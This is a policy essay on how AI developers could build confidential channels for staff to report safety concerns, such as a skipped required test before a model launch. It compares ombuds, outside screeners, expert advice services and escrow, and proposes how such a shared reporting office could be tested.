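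Whoever receives the report could remove details before passing it on, so that more people could plausibly have written it. Taking out the remark from the small meeting and the name of the test would cut the suspicion of the objector from 71% to 15%. But the investigator would then have to look through every required test to find the missing one. That extra work is reasonable when the company keeps good records, but the delay is a serious drawback when the launch is tomorrow.

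The engineer could also protect herself by never objecting openly, but that would be bad for safety, because a question at a launch meeting may get the test done that afternoon. If staff learn that people who object openly are the first to be suspected whenever someone reports anonymously, some will stop objecting.

### Investigators have questions

A counsellor can ask whatever she likes because she doesn't pass on the answers. When a case manager asks an anonymous reporter how she knows about the missing test, her answer may help the company identify her. If she says she heard it from the person who cancelled the test, the investigator has a better lead, but the company also has far fewer people who could have made the report.

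Many anonymous reporters never see follow-up questions. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system, up from 26% the year before but below the 2019 peak of 36%. Some reports needed no follow-up, so the low return rate overstates how often questions go unanswered. An engineer who is seriously worried about a model is also more likely to log back in than someone complaining about a rude colleague.

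Even with a willing reporter, written messages are a slow way to discuss a technical judgement. An expert who doubts the colleague's argument about a dangerous model might need to see his data, suggest another explanation and hear his answer. This could take half an hour face to face, but a week through an anonymous web form. One or two messages would probably be enough for the missing test.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

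A call about grief or debt rarely includes information the employer owns, but a report about a model may reveal unreleased capabilities, security weaknesses or, in the worst case, instructions for making a weapon. The developer would want to approve any outsider who received such material, and the outsider would need to store it securely. Hackers have already stolen data from a large EAP provider, and a collection of AI companies' worst safety problems would be a much more attractive target.

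The law protects the engineer only if she tells certain people. SB 53 protects a covered employee who discloses a danger to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An outside counsellor or independent adviser isn't on the list. California's lawmakers also wrote in the law that the public may not see these reports because they may contain information that could threaten public safety.

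European law is more accommodating. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019) makes it lawful to include trade secrets in a report that meets the Directive's conditions, if the reporter reasonably believes they are necessary to reveal the breach. Authorities may use those secrets only as far as they need to follow up the report properly. The Directive does not override rules on classified information, which could matter when a report concerns a model with military uses.

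The reporter can often leave the secrets out. The engineer only needs to name the test and the release, and someone inside the company can look up the rest. Her colleague could point to the internal document containing his results instead of attaching it. But if only a few people have opened that document, the company may be able to identify him from its access logs.

### Hiding can weaken a retaliation claim

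An employee who sues for retaliation usually has to show that her report was a reason for the punishment, which is hard if the employer can say it never knew the report was hers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under Section 806* (2020), which govern complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, OSHA will not investigate unless the employee alleges facts suggesting that the employer "knew or suspected" that she had engaged in protected activity. Suspicious timing can be enough at this stage. SB 53 doesn't mention knowledge, but it requires her report to have contributed to the punishment, and a manager who doesn't connect the report with her can't punish her for it.

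This would hardly matter if a firewall worked perfectly, since nobody would know whom to punish. But if it only mostly works, a manager who is 50% sure that the engineer reported him may leave her off the next project, and she will have no evidence that he suspected her.

A lower court had thrown out Godsey's case because the government, which sued on her behalf, could not prove that the company knew she had complained. The Eighth Circuit reversed, reasoning that it would be strange to protect an employee whose boss knew she had complained but not one whose boss merely suspected it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the company had retaliated. The ruling does not bind courts in California and concerns workplace safety law, although the Sarbanes-Oxley rules also treat an employer's suspicion as enough.

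Employees still need evidence of the suspicion. Godsey had evidence because the president had told a government inspector about his suspicion, but a more careful executive would have kept quiet. *When “Someone Should Have Told Her” Isn’t Enough for a Retaliation Claim* (2026), a post on the employment law blog The Employer Handbook, describes an employee who argued that the person who fired her must have known about her complaint because company policy required managers to pass complaints up. The court called this speculation. An AI engineer behind a firewall would have an even weaker argument, because the policy would require staff to keep her name from her manager.

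Even proof that a manager knew who made a report may not be enough to win a retaliation case. SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals, describes a Walmart assistant manager who told the company's ethics hotline that her store manager was soliciting sexual favours from employees. During the investigation, he indicated that he knew she had made the complaint. Walmart fired her weeks later over her handling of a suspected shoplifter. She lost her retaliation case because someone more senior had reviewed the evidence himself and recommended her dismissal.

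Putting her name to a concern doesn't guarantee protection either. *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim* (Berkman, 2026) describes a technology executive who objected to what he saw as misleading claims about a product. The judge accepted that he reasonably believed shareholders could be misled, but found he had not shown that his employer knew he was engaging in protected whistleblowing. An engineer who raises the missing test as an ordinary technical point, as OpenAI encourages, could face a similar problem.

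The EU handles this better. Once an employee shows that she reported and then suffered some harm at work, the court must presume retaliation unless the employer proves it had proper grounds. She doesn't have to start by proving what her manager knew, but she must prove that the report was hers, so an anonymous reporter would need to keep her login details or a receipt. In the US, the same receipt would prove that she had reported, but not that anyone had guessed it was her.

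### Are anonymous reports often wrong?

A false story told to a counsellor does little harm because nobody acts on it, but a false safety report can delay a release and damage a colleague's career. The Whistleblower Directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, and OpenAI does not protect them from retaliation, but someone who invents a report anonymously faces no consequences because nobody can identify them.

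Organisations confirm anonymous reports less often than named ones. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, investigators confirmed 34% of anonymous reports in 2025, at least in part, and 50% of named ones. The gap has hardly changed in three years. These rates exclude cases closed for lack of information, which are probably more common when investigators can't identify the reporter. If 20 of every 100 anonymous reports were closed for that reason, the organisation would confirm about 27 of the 100, not 34.

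Some of the gap probably comes from what people report anonymously. The table gives shares of all reports in NAVEX's data, and the last column combines named and anonymous reports.

| Subject of the report | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
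| Workplace civility | 43% | 48% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |

People tend to withhold their names when they complain about how someone treated them, and those complaints are often hard to prove even when the reporter is named. Reports about product quality and safety are the closest to a concern about an AI model, and investigators confirmed more than two-thirds of them. That is encouraging for the engineer, whose claim investigators can check against records. But most people who reported product problems gave their names, so the figure doesn't show how often investigators confirmed anonymous reports.

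The reporting channel seems to matter as well. Web reports are more often anonymous than hotline calls (71% against 50% at the median), yet organisations substantiate a larger share of them (39% against 33%), so anonymity can't be the only thing that lowers the substantiation rate. The rate is highest, at 60%, for reports made outside both channels, most of which are made in person and nearly all of which are named.

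An unsubstantiated report isn't necessarily false, let alone malicious. Walmart found the assistant manager's allegations unsubstantiated shortly after firing her, then dismissed the store manager for gross sexual misconduct when another employee reported him. NAVEX's figures don't separate lies from honest mistakes or from true reports that investigators failed to confirm, so they can't show how common malicious reports are.

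If 34% of anonymous reports were confirmed, a company would investigate about two unconfirmed reports for each confirmed one. That seems easy to accept when investigating means looking up whether a test took place. Halting a release each time someone anonymously called a model dangerous would be harder to justify, so the company should check the claim first.

Fairness to the accused also limits privacy. The Whistleblower Directive gives people named in a report the right to be heard and to see their file. If the engineer blames her manager, he may eventually read part of her account, and he is probably the person best able to work out who wrote it.

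### Could an EAP take these calls?

An AI developer already pays for a confidential employee assistance programme (EAP), but that service may not be suitable for safety reports. An engineer can tell an EAP counsellor that she is frightened, that her manager ignored her, or that she can't decide whether to report. But if she explains how a model evades its safeguards, she may be disclosing a trade secret to someone outside the company.

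The exceptions to confidentiality would seldom help. A therapist's duty to warn in American law comes from a 1976 California ruling about a patient who told his psychologist he intended to kill a particular woman and later did. In California today, the duty depends on a serious threat of violence by the patient against a reasonably identifiable victim. The engineer isn't threatening anyone, and the victims of a model that helps strangers make weapons could be anyone. Many colleagues would also dispute that the danger exists. A counsellor who called the company or the police would be breaking confidence based on a prediction she couldn't evaluate.

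The company could ask the engineer to sign a release letting the counsellor pass on her concern. But the counsellor would lack the expertise to explain it well, so the engineer might as well write the report herself. The arrangement would also deter some other callers. An employee with a drinking problem may not call at all after hearing that the EAP passes some of what it learns to management, even if it passes on only concerns about models.

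Counselling could still make a report more likely. A few sessions might help the engineer sleep, separate her anger at her manager from her worry about the model, and decide whether she could live with the consequences of speaking up. If she decides not to report, the model is as dangerous as before. The Whistleblower Directive requires countries to give whistleblowers access to free, independent advice on their rights, and allows countries to offer psychological support too. It treats these as separate services, which seems sensible, since a good therapist may know nothing about employment law.

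Managers also have to be careful about suggesting the EAP to someone who has raised a concern. The Directive lists "psychiatric or medical referrals" as a form of retaliation, alongside dismissal and blacklisting. If an engineer warns her manager about a model and he suggests seeing a counsellor, he may mean it kindly, but she could conclude that he thinks she is imagining the problem.

### How pilot support programmes handle safety

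European airlines have pilot support programmes, which are closer to what an AI developer would need. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot who had hidden his mental illness from his employer deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The aviation safety reference site SKYbrary traces the programmes to a task force that the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, set up after the crash (*Pilot Support Programme*, 2025). The EU rule requiring them took effect on 14 February 2021, according to guidance from Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen (*Implementeringsstöd Support Programme*, 2021).

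Britain has kept the rule. *CAT.GEN.MPA.215 Support programme*, from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), requires airlines to give flight crew access to a "proactive and non-punitive" programme for any problem that could affect their ability to fly safely. Under the CAA's *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.215(a) Support programme*, pilots can refer themselves, and the programme should help them get professional advice and, where appropriate, temporary relief from flying. In many programmes, they first speak to another pilot who has some training in listening and already understands the job.

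Confidentiality works much as it does in an EAP. Without the pilot's consent, the airline may receive only anonymised information, such as aggregate statistics. But the CAA's *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.215(b) Support programme* adds that the airline and the programme's provider should agree in advance how they will proceed "in case of a serious safety concern". The pilots' union BALPA tells its members that no details will leave the programme without their consent, except in very rare cases of a threat to their own safety or that of others. Pilots can therefore know the limit before they decide whether to call.

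The programmes seem to work well for those who use them. According to slides EASA (2025) presented at a helicopter symposium, satisfaction was above 90%, and 87% of cases had a moderate or significant effect on the pilot's personal or professional life. Pilots who stayed away because of the safety exception would not appear in these figures, so we can't tell from them how many pilots the exception puts off.

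Defining the exception has been difficult even in aviation. EPPSI (2020), a European initiative that promotes peer support for pilots, notes that the EU rules require procedures for an "immediate and evident safety threat", but not explicitly for peer intervention. National law can also restrict disclosure. According to EBAA, the European business aviation association, doctors and psychologists in most countries may pass personal information only to prosecutors, so a psychologist there who suspects that a pilot is suicidal can't go straight to the aviation authority. An AI developer that wrote a safety exception into its EAP contract would have to check whether the counsellors could lawfully follow it.

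When a pilot calls, the danger is usually the pilot's own condition, and the airline can remove it by giving that one person time off. The AI engineer is fit for work, and the company may have to withdraw a product to deal with the problem she has found. The company could still tell staff in advance which facts an adviser would have to pass on, such as a required test that nobody ran before a release. Such a rule would be much harder to write for her colleague's belief that a model is becoming dangerous, because the adviser would first have to decide whether he was right.

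## How could a separated channel for AI lab staff work?

An AI developer could let someone outside the company hear an engineer's concern in full and pass on only what the company needs to check it. No developer appears to do this yet, but most of the parts exist. Many organisations have an ombuds who hears staff in confidence. An outside lawyer or officer could screen reports and relay them. AIWI's Third Opinion service puts staff questions to independent experts. Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in technology and government, holds a person's statement in escrow until somebody else reports the same thing.

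| Design | Who learns the name | Who reads the content | Who must act | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ombuds | The ombuds | The ombuds, and others if the person agrees | Nobody | The employer |
| Outside screener | The screener, unless the report is anonymous | The screener in full, the company in an edited version | A company officer, if the contract says so | One employer, or several together |
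| Outside advice | A lawyer usually, Third Opinion not necessarily | A lawyer in full, Third Opinion's experts without any secrets | Nobody | Donors, or the person seeking advice |
| Escrow | The escrow's staff, if the person gives contact details | At present, the escrow's legal team | Nobody | A foundation and individual donors |

### An ombuds

The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) lists the profession's existing rules beside proposed revisions. An ombuds reports to the highest level of the organisation but does not make decisions for it or conduct formal investigations. She needs a person's permission to act on their concern, unless she can act without revealing who raised it. She may break confidentiality if she sees an imminent risk of serious harm.

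The existing rules forbid permanent records of anything confidential. The January proposal would forbid only records that identify someone, so an ombuds could keep a note without names about a missing test and notice if it happened again. According to Ombuds Blog's *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (2026), members could comment on the final draft until 16 July, before it went to the association's board.

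No leading AI developer appears to have an ombuds of this kind. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three reporting routes, none of which is an ombuds, and OpenAI's hotline leads to its Compliance team. Having someone with the title of ombudsman would not be enough, because some companies give that title to compliance officers who take formal reports, as Rowe and MacAllister (2025) note in *The Unique—and Effective—Quartet of Standards of Practice of Organizational Ombuds*. Most real ombuds work inside the organisation, but an employer can also hire one from outside, according to Howard (2022) in *What Is an Organizational Ombuds*.

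The few available figures suggest that more people might use an ombuds than a hotline. Auburn University's *2011-2012 Ombuds Report* (2012) estimates that 1% to 5% of employees use the ombuds at American colleges and universities. The International Ombuds Association's *2024 IOA Annual Report* says that 16 people, less than 1.5% of the association's members, visited its own ombuds. At 1% to 5%, an ombuds at an AI company with 3,000 staff would have 30 to 150 visitors a year, compared with about 12 calls to a typical hotline. But most visitors would probably come about a manager or a colleague, and few about a dangerous model.

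The main problem with an ombuds is that a report to one does not count as a report to the company. If an engineer told only the ombuds about a missing test, executives could truthfully say that nobody had reported it to the company. California's SB 53 also might not protect the engineer, because an ombuds has no authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Rowe and MacAllister reply that an ombuds helps people get information to managers who can act, for example through a detailed anonymous letter or a "generic approach" that doesn't mention the case. The ombuds might suggest that managers check the test records for every launch in the past year, which would find the missing test without pointing to anyone. Mary Rowe, who was MIT's ombuds for decades, adds that an ombuds has more influence than her lack of formal power suggests. In *Operationally Useful Data and OO Value* (2026), she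 describes discussing anonymous statistics with leaders every week. This would work well with executives who want to know about problems, but badly with those who have already decided to ship, because an ombuds can't set them a deadline.

A court may also force an ombuds to disclose what staff told her. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) urges states to pass a model law protecting what people tell an ombuds, partly because ombuds struggle to persuade courts that these conversations are privileged. An ombuds who receives a subpoena may have to choose between breaking her promise of confidentiality and risking contempt of court. The model law would spare her that choice, but it would also require her to oppose disclosure, and the employee could not waive the protection. An engineer who sued for retaliation might therefore be unable to make the ombuds confirm that he had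 raised the matter with her.

### An outside lawyer or officer who relays reports

An outside screener would read the whole report, question its author, remove anything that identified them and send the rest to a named executive. Britain's CIRAS does much the same for rail workers, and European law lets a company hire a law firm to run its reporting channel. No AI developer has described such an arrangement, so there are no figures on how many staff would use one.

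The closest published proposal for AI, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), covers outside evaluators who assess a developer's models from within the company. It suggests that they take significant concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if the matter is particularly serious or unresolved, and in exceptional cases to the government. It acknowledges that developers may not agree to reporting outside the company while the assessments are voluntary. A developer's own staff could use the same sequence, with the screener passing on the report at each stage.

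Staff may reasonably doubt whose side the screener is on. If the company hires an outside law firm as its own lawyer, the firm would have the same duty to protect the company that AIWI objected to in OpenAI's legal team. The firm could also do more damage than a web form, because it would know the engineer's name and everything she had said.

The company could reduce this risk by hiring the screener as a neutral officer instead of as its lawyer, and by promising in the contract never to ask who made a report. The engineer would still need her own lawyer. Unlike any independent adviser, though, the screener could hear trade secrets from her, because the company could authorise its staff in advance to share them.

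### Advice from outside the company

AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes a service for people who aren't sure whether they should be worried. An employee writes a question that contains no confidential information and nothing that identifies the company. She submits it through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, and gets a login to check for replies. AIWI helps her reword the question, finds independent experts and passes messages between them. It deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity and promises not to act on a question without her consent.

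In AIWI's example, a man is uneasy because his lab doesn't publish its model evaluations. He first asks whether it should. After a call with AIWI, he instead asks what a lab should consider when deciding whether to publish, and what other leading labs have done. The experts take about three weeks to answer.

An engineer who had found a missing test might ask when a developer could reasonably release a model without a test that its own framework requires. The experts could explain what would count as a good reason, but they couldn't tell her whether her company had one, because they wouldn't know which company or test she meant. An answer that took three weeks would also come too late if the launch were on Friday. A colleague who only suspects that a model is becoming dangerous would get more from the service, because he needs help judging what kind of evidence should worry him.

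AIWI says the questions are only a first stage. If the employee is still concerned, AIWI refers her to organisations that can hear the confidential facts under legal privilege, introduces those organisations to the experts where the law allows, and helps find money for legal costs.

AIWI does not appear to have published how many people use Third Opinion. A larger organisation, The Signals Network, supports whistleblowers who have contributed to published reports of serious wrongdoing. Its *Impact Report 2025* (2026) counts 556 requests and 79 people supported, or about one person for every seven requests. Its *2025 in Focus* says that the number of people supported nearly doubled from 2024, and that 11% of its cases were in technology and AI. That is only about nine people, so a surge of requests from AI companies could easily exceed what such groups can handle.

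Independent advisers also have to earn trust without a contract or professional licence. When the writer of the blog AI Lab Watch offered confidential advice to lab employees, a reader asked for strong evidence that he could keep a secret. He replied that he couldn't really provide any, according to the comments on AI Lab Watch's *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*. Third Opinion avoids some of this problem by not asking for secrets. However, *Launching Third Opinion* acknowledges that a court might force the service to hand over any conversation it had not yet deleted.

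### An escrow

Psst tries to address a different problem, people's reluctance to speak first. It began taking submissions in January 2025, according to the journalism magazine CJR (2025). An employee deposits a statement, and Psst looks for others with similar concerns at the same organisation. If it finds any, they can come forward together, with more evidence and less attention on any one of them. The US military's CATCH programme applies the same idea to sexual assault cases.

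Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 deposits in a test version of its safe, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. It had matched at least one employee with a colleague, but most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away instead of waiting for a match. Jones (2025) reported in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that Psst's five employees did the matching themselves, and that a private technology foundation and individual donors funded the organisation.

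People who use Psst's safe today have to trust its staff. Psst encrypts each deposit but asks the depositor a few questions so that its legal team can decide whether to decrypt it. *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, describes a prototype the lab built that would require less trust. The prototype splits an encrypted statement into fragments and stores them on separate servers, which release them only when enough matching statements have arrived. The lab also built ways to prove that a depositor works at the company. In one, she sends a code disguised as a grocery list from her work email address, and a cryptographic signature shows that the email is genuine, but her employer's mail system may keep a copy of the list.

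The prototype matches statements by company and by type of issue, such as "fraud" or "AI safety". Two engineers worried about different models would therefore match, but two who saw the same missing test might not if one of them labelled it fraud. In a funding request, Psst's *Re-inventing whistleblowing as collective action* acknowledges problems with recognising patterns and verifying users.

Waiting for a match is dangerous when the model is already in use. Suppose six people know about a missing test. One has deposited a statement, and each of the other five has a 10% chance of doing the same. The chance that at least one of them does is 41%, so the first statement would stay sealed about three times in five.

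Psst also offers immediate legal advice, so it can reasonably say that nobody has to wait. Its co-founder Jennifer Gibson told GIJN that people increasingly have only small pieces of the information. An escrow suits those people much better than it suits someone who knows the whole story.

### One channel built from these parts

Suppose four AI developers pay an independent office to receive safety concerns from their staff. An evaluation engineer at one of them believes her team skipped a required test before launching a model last week. The deadlines below are suggestions, and no developer has agreed to them.

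**Advice.** She calls the office from her own phone, and it connects her with a lawyer who acts only for her. The lawyer asks how she knows about the test and who else does, then asks one of the office's technical advisers to check whether the framework allows exceptions. Her company has authorised staff to discuss its models with the office, so she can speak freely. The office doesn't send the company any record of the call. It charges a flat fee per employee, as many EAPs do, so the company can't tell from the invoice that she called.

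This step fails if she doesn't know that the office exists, or is afraid to ask about it. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports a former insider's claim that managers would automatically hear if someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. The companies should therefore train everyone, so that managers can't infer anything about a person from their attendance.

The engineer can stop after the call, and the company will never hear from the office. To lose fewer reports this way, the office could offer to hold a sealed statement from her for 14 days. It would then ask again whether she wanted to go ahead, or ask sooner if a second person reported the same launch, and tell her about that report. The office might also reserve the right to act without her consent when lives are in immediate danger, but it would have to say so before she described the problem.

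**Removing the clues.** She decides to go on. Her first draft says that her manager cancelled the test at a meeting of three people, which would make her easy to identify. A screener helps her rewrite it to ask the company for records of every test the framework required for that launch. She has to approve the wording, because the screener doesn't know who attended which meeting. The office's technical adviser then looks through the records, so the company doesn't learn in advance which test she had in mind.

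The office could even hide whether anyone had reported, by also checking launches at random. Suppose it checked half of all launches this way, and one launch in ten led to a report. A manager who saw a check would then put the chance that a report had prompted it at about 18%. Suppose also that 30 people might have known that the team had skipped a test, and that one of them had objected openly. If the manager would have put the chance that she was the reporter at 15% when he knew someone had reported, random checks would lower it to about 3%. But the company would then have received a routine request and not a report, which could weaken her legal position if it punished her anyway, so her lawyer would have to explain the choice to her. Random checks would also not help a colleague whose concern rests on a judgement that no record can confirm.

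If the engineer chooses, the office relays a report to a named executive who did not approve the launch. She gets a dated copy with the exact wording, which proves what the company knew and when, but not that anyone there knew who had reported it. She should keep the copy at home, because storing it on her work laptop would undo much of the office's effort to protect her identity.

The company has five working days to produce the records, or one day if the launch hasn't happened yet. It might get 20 days for a disputed judgement. The executive must reply in writing with the evidence and a decision. The records may show that another team ran the test under a different name, in which case the engineer was wrong and nobody at work needs to know. If the test is missing, the company can run it, restrict the model in the meantime, or explain why it will do neither. The company could most easily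 evade this step by giving a vague assurance, so the technical adviser checks the answer and the engineer can comment on it before the office closes the case.

If the company misses the deadline or gives a poor answer, the office takes the report to a committee of the board. OpenAI already has a safety and security committee, chaired by Zico Kolter. In September 2026, the company named Paul Christiano, a former employee who had advised the US government on AI safety, as a member, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He could probably follow a technical argument about a missing test without executives interpreting it for him. But a committee is of little use to staff who have no right to bring a case to it. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded eight companies and gave each of them zero for a formal right to appeal the outcome of an investigation.

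The directors might still side with management. The office could not overrule them, so its last duty would be to tell the engineer that the process had ended. Her lawyer could then help her go to California's Attorney General with the receipt.

**Published counts.** Each year, the office publishes how many people called, how many reports it relayed, how many the companies confirmed, how long they took and how many people complained of retaliation. AIWI recommends publishing similar figures and says that none of the major AI companies does so. It also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing. When the numbers are small, the office should combine the four developers' figures, just as Auburn's ombuds leaves a line blank if only one or two people raised an issue. Combined figures could conceal that one company ignores its staff, so the office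 should always name any company that missed a deadline.

### What if the office depends on the company's money?

An office that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to annoy the developer. The pressure would rarely be obvious, but the office might accept a weak answer, describe a skipped test as a "documentation gap", or advise a caller that her case wasn't worth pursuing. White and Sharar made a similar criticism of EAPs, and an office that could embarrass its client would face much more pressure.

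Sharing the cost among several companies would make it harder for any one of them to close the office by leaving. If four contributed equally, one departure would remove only a quarter of the budget. The companies could also pay three years in advance and agree that any company that left early must publish its reasons. Staff could choose some of the office's trustees. Ombuds face the same funding problem, and the American Bar Association's commentary says that an ombuds in a legal dispute with the employer must have separate funds to pay a lawyer.

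None of this removes the conflict completely, because all four companies would prefer fewer embarrassing reports. Donors could pay instead, as they do for Psst, but they might lose interest, and a company that isn't paying has less reason to answer promptly. A compulsory levy on large developers would probably be safest, but it would need a new law.

### How to test whether it works

The companies could introduce the office in stages and compare the staff who had it with those still waiting. For example, eight divisions across the four developers could draw lots for a starting date, with two joining every six months. The researchers would measure each division for at least six months before it joined and for a year afterwards. Comparing them with the waiting divisions would help the researchers distinguish the office's effect from that of a scandal or new law that changed reporting everywhere.

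Staff in different divisions talk to each other, which would make a comparison between divisions less clear. A leak in one division could frighten people in all of them. Introducing the office one company at a time would reduce this problem, but with only four companies, one unusual company could distort the result.

| Measure | How to collect it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Ask staff to name the office and say what it tells their employer | Publicity at the start may wear off |
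| Trust | Have outsiders run an anonymous survey | The most distrustful staff may not answer |
| Reports per 1,000 staff | Count every route, including managers and the old hotline | Staff may simply switch routes |
| Share substantiated | Have the same outside reviewers judge cases before and after | Removing details may make true reports harder to confirm |
| Time to action | Count the days until a test, a new safeguard or a reasoned refusal | Easy cases finish first |
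| Retaliation | Have the office ask reporters about pay, projects and departures after 6 and 12 months | People may not know why they lost a project |

The office would have to collect the retaliation figures itself, because the company shouldn't know which staff to ask. OpenAI follows up after 30 to 45 days, which is probably too early to catch a missed promotion. The Future of Life Institute looks for at least 12 months of monitoring, and in late 2025 no company received any credit for this.

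Changes in awareness and trust would be measurable first. A survey of 500 staff before and another 500 after could reliably detect a rise in trust from 40% to 50%. Reports are much rarer. Four companies with 3,000 staff each might expect about 48 a year at the usual hotline rate. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for a rise to 72, but it could easily explain a rise to 56.

Even a large rise in reports would prove little by itself. Suppose reports at one company go from 12 to 30 a year, while the number that investigators confirm goes from six to seven. The company has 17 more unconfirmed reports to deal with and has learned of one more real problem. At another company, reports go only from 12 to 14, but confirmed ones rise from six to ten, and the typical time the company takes to act falls from 40 days to 12. The second company has gained more from the office. Reports can also fall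 because a company has fixed the things that worried people.

The researchers need to know how many problems staff see but don't report, and audits could provide an estimate. Whenever an audit found that a team had skipped a required test, the auditors could ask the office whether anyone had already reported it. If staff had reported two of ten such failures before the office opened and six of ten afterwards, that would be much better evidence than an increase in calls. The auditors would need to choose launches at random, because checking only those that drew complaints would mostly turn up problems staff had already reported.
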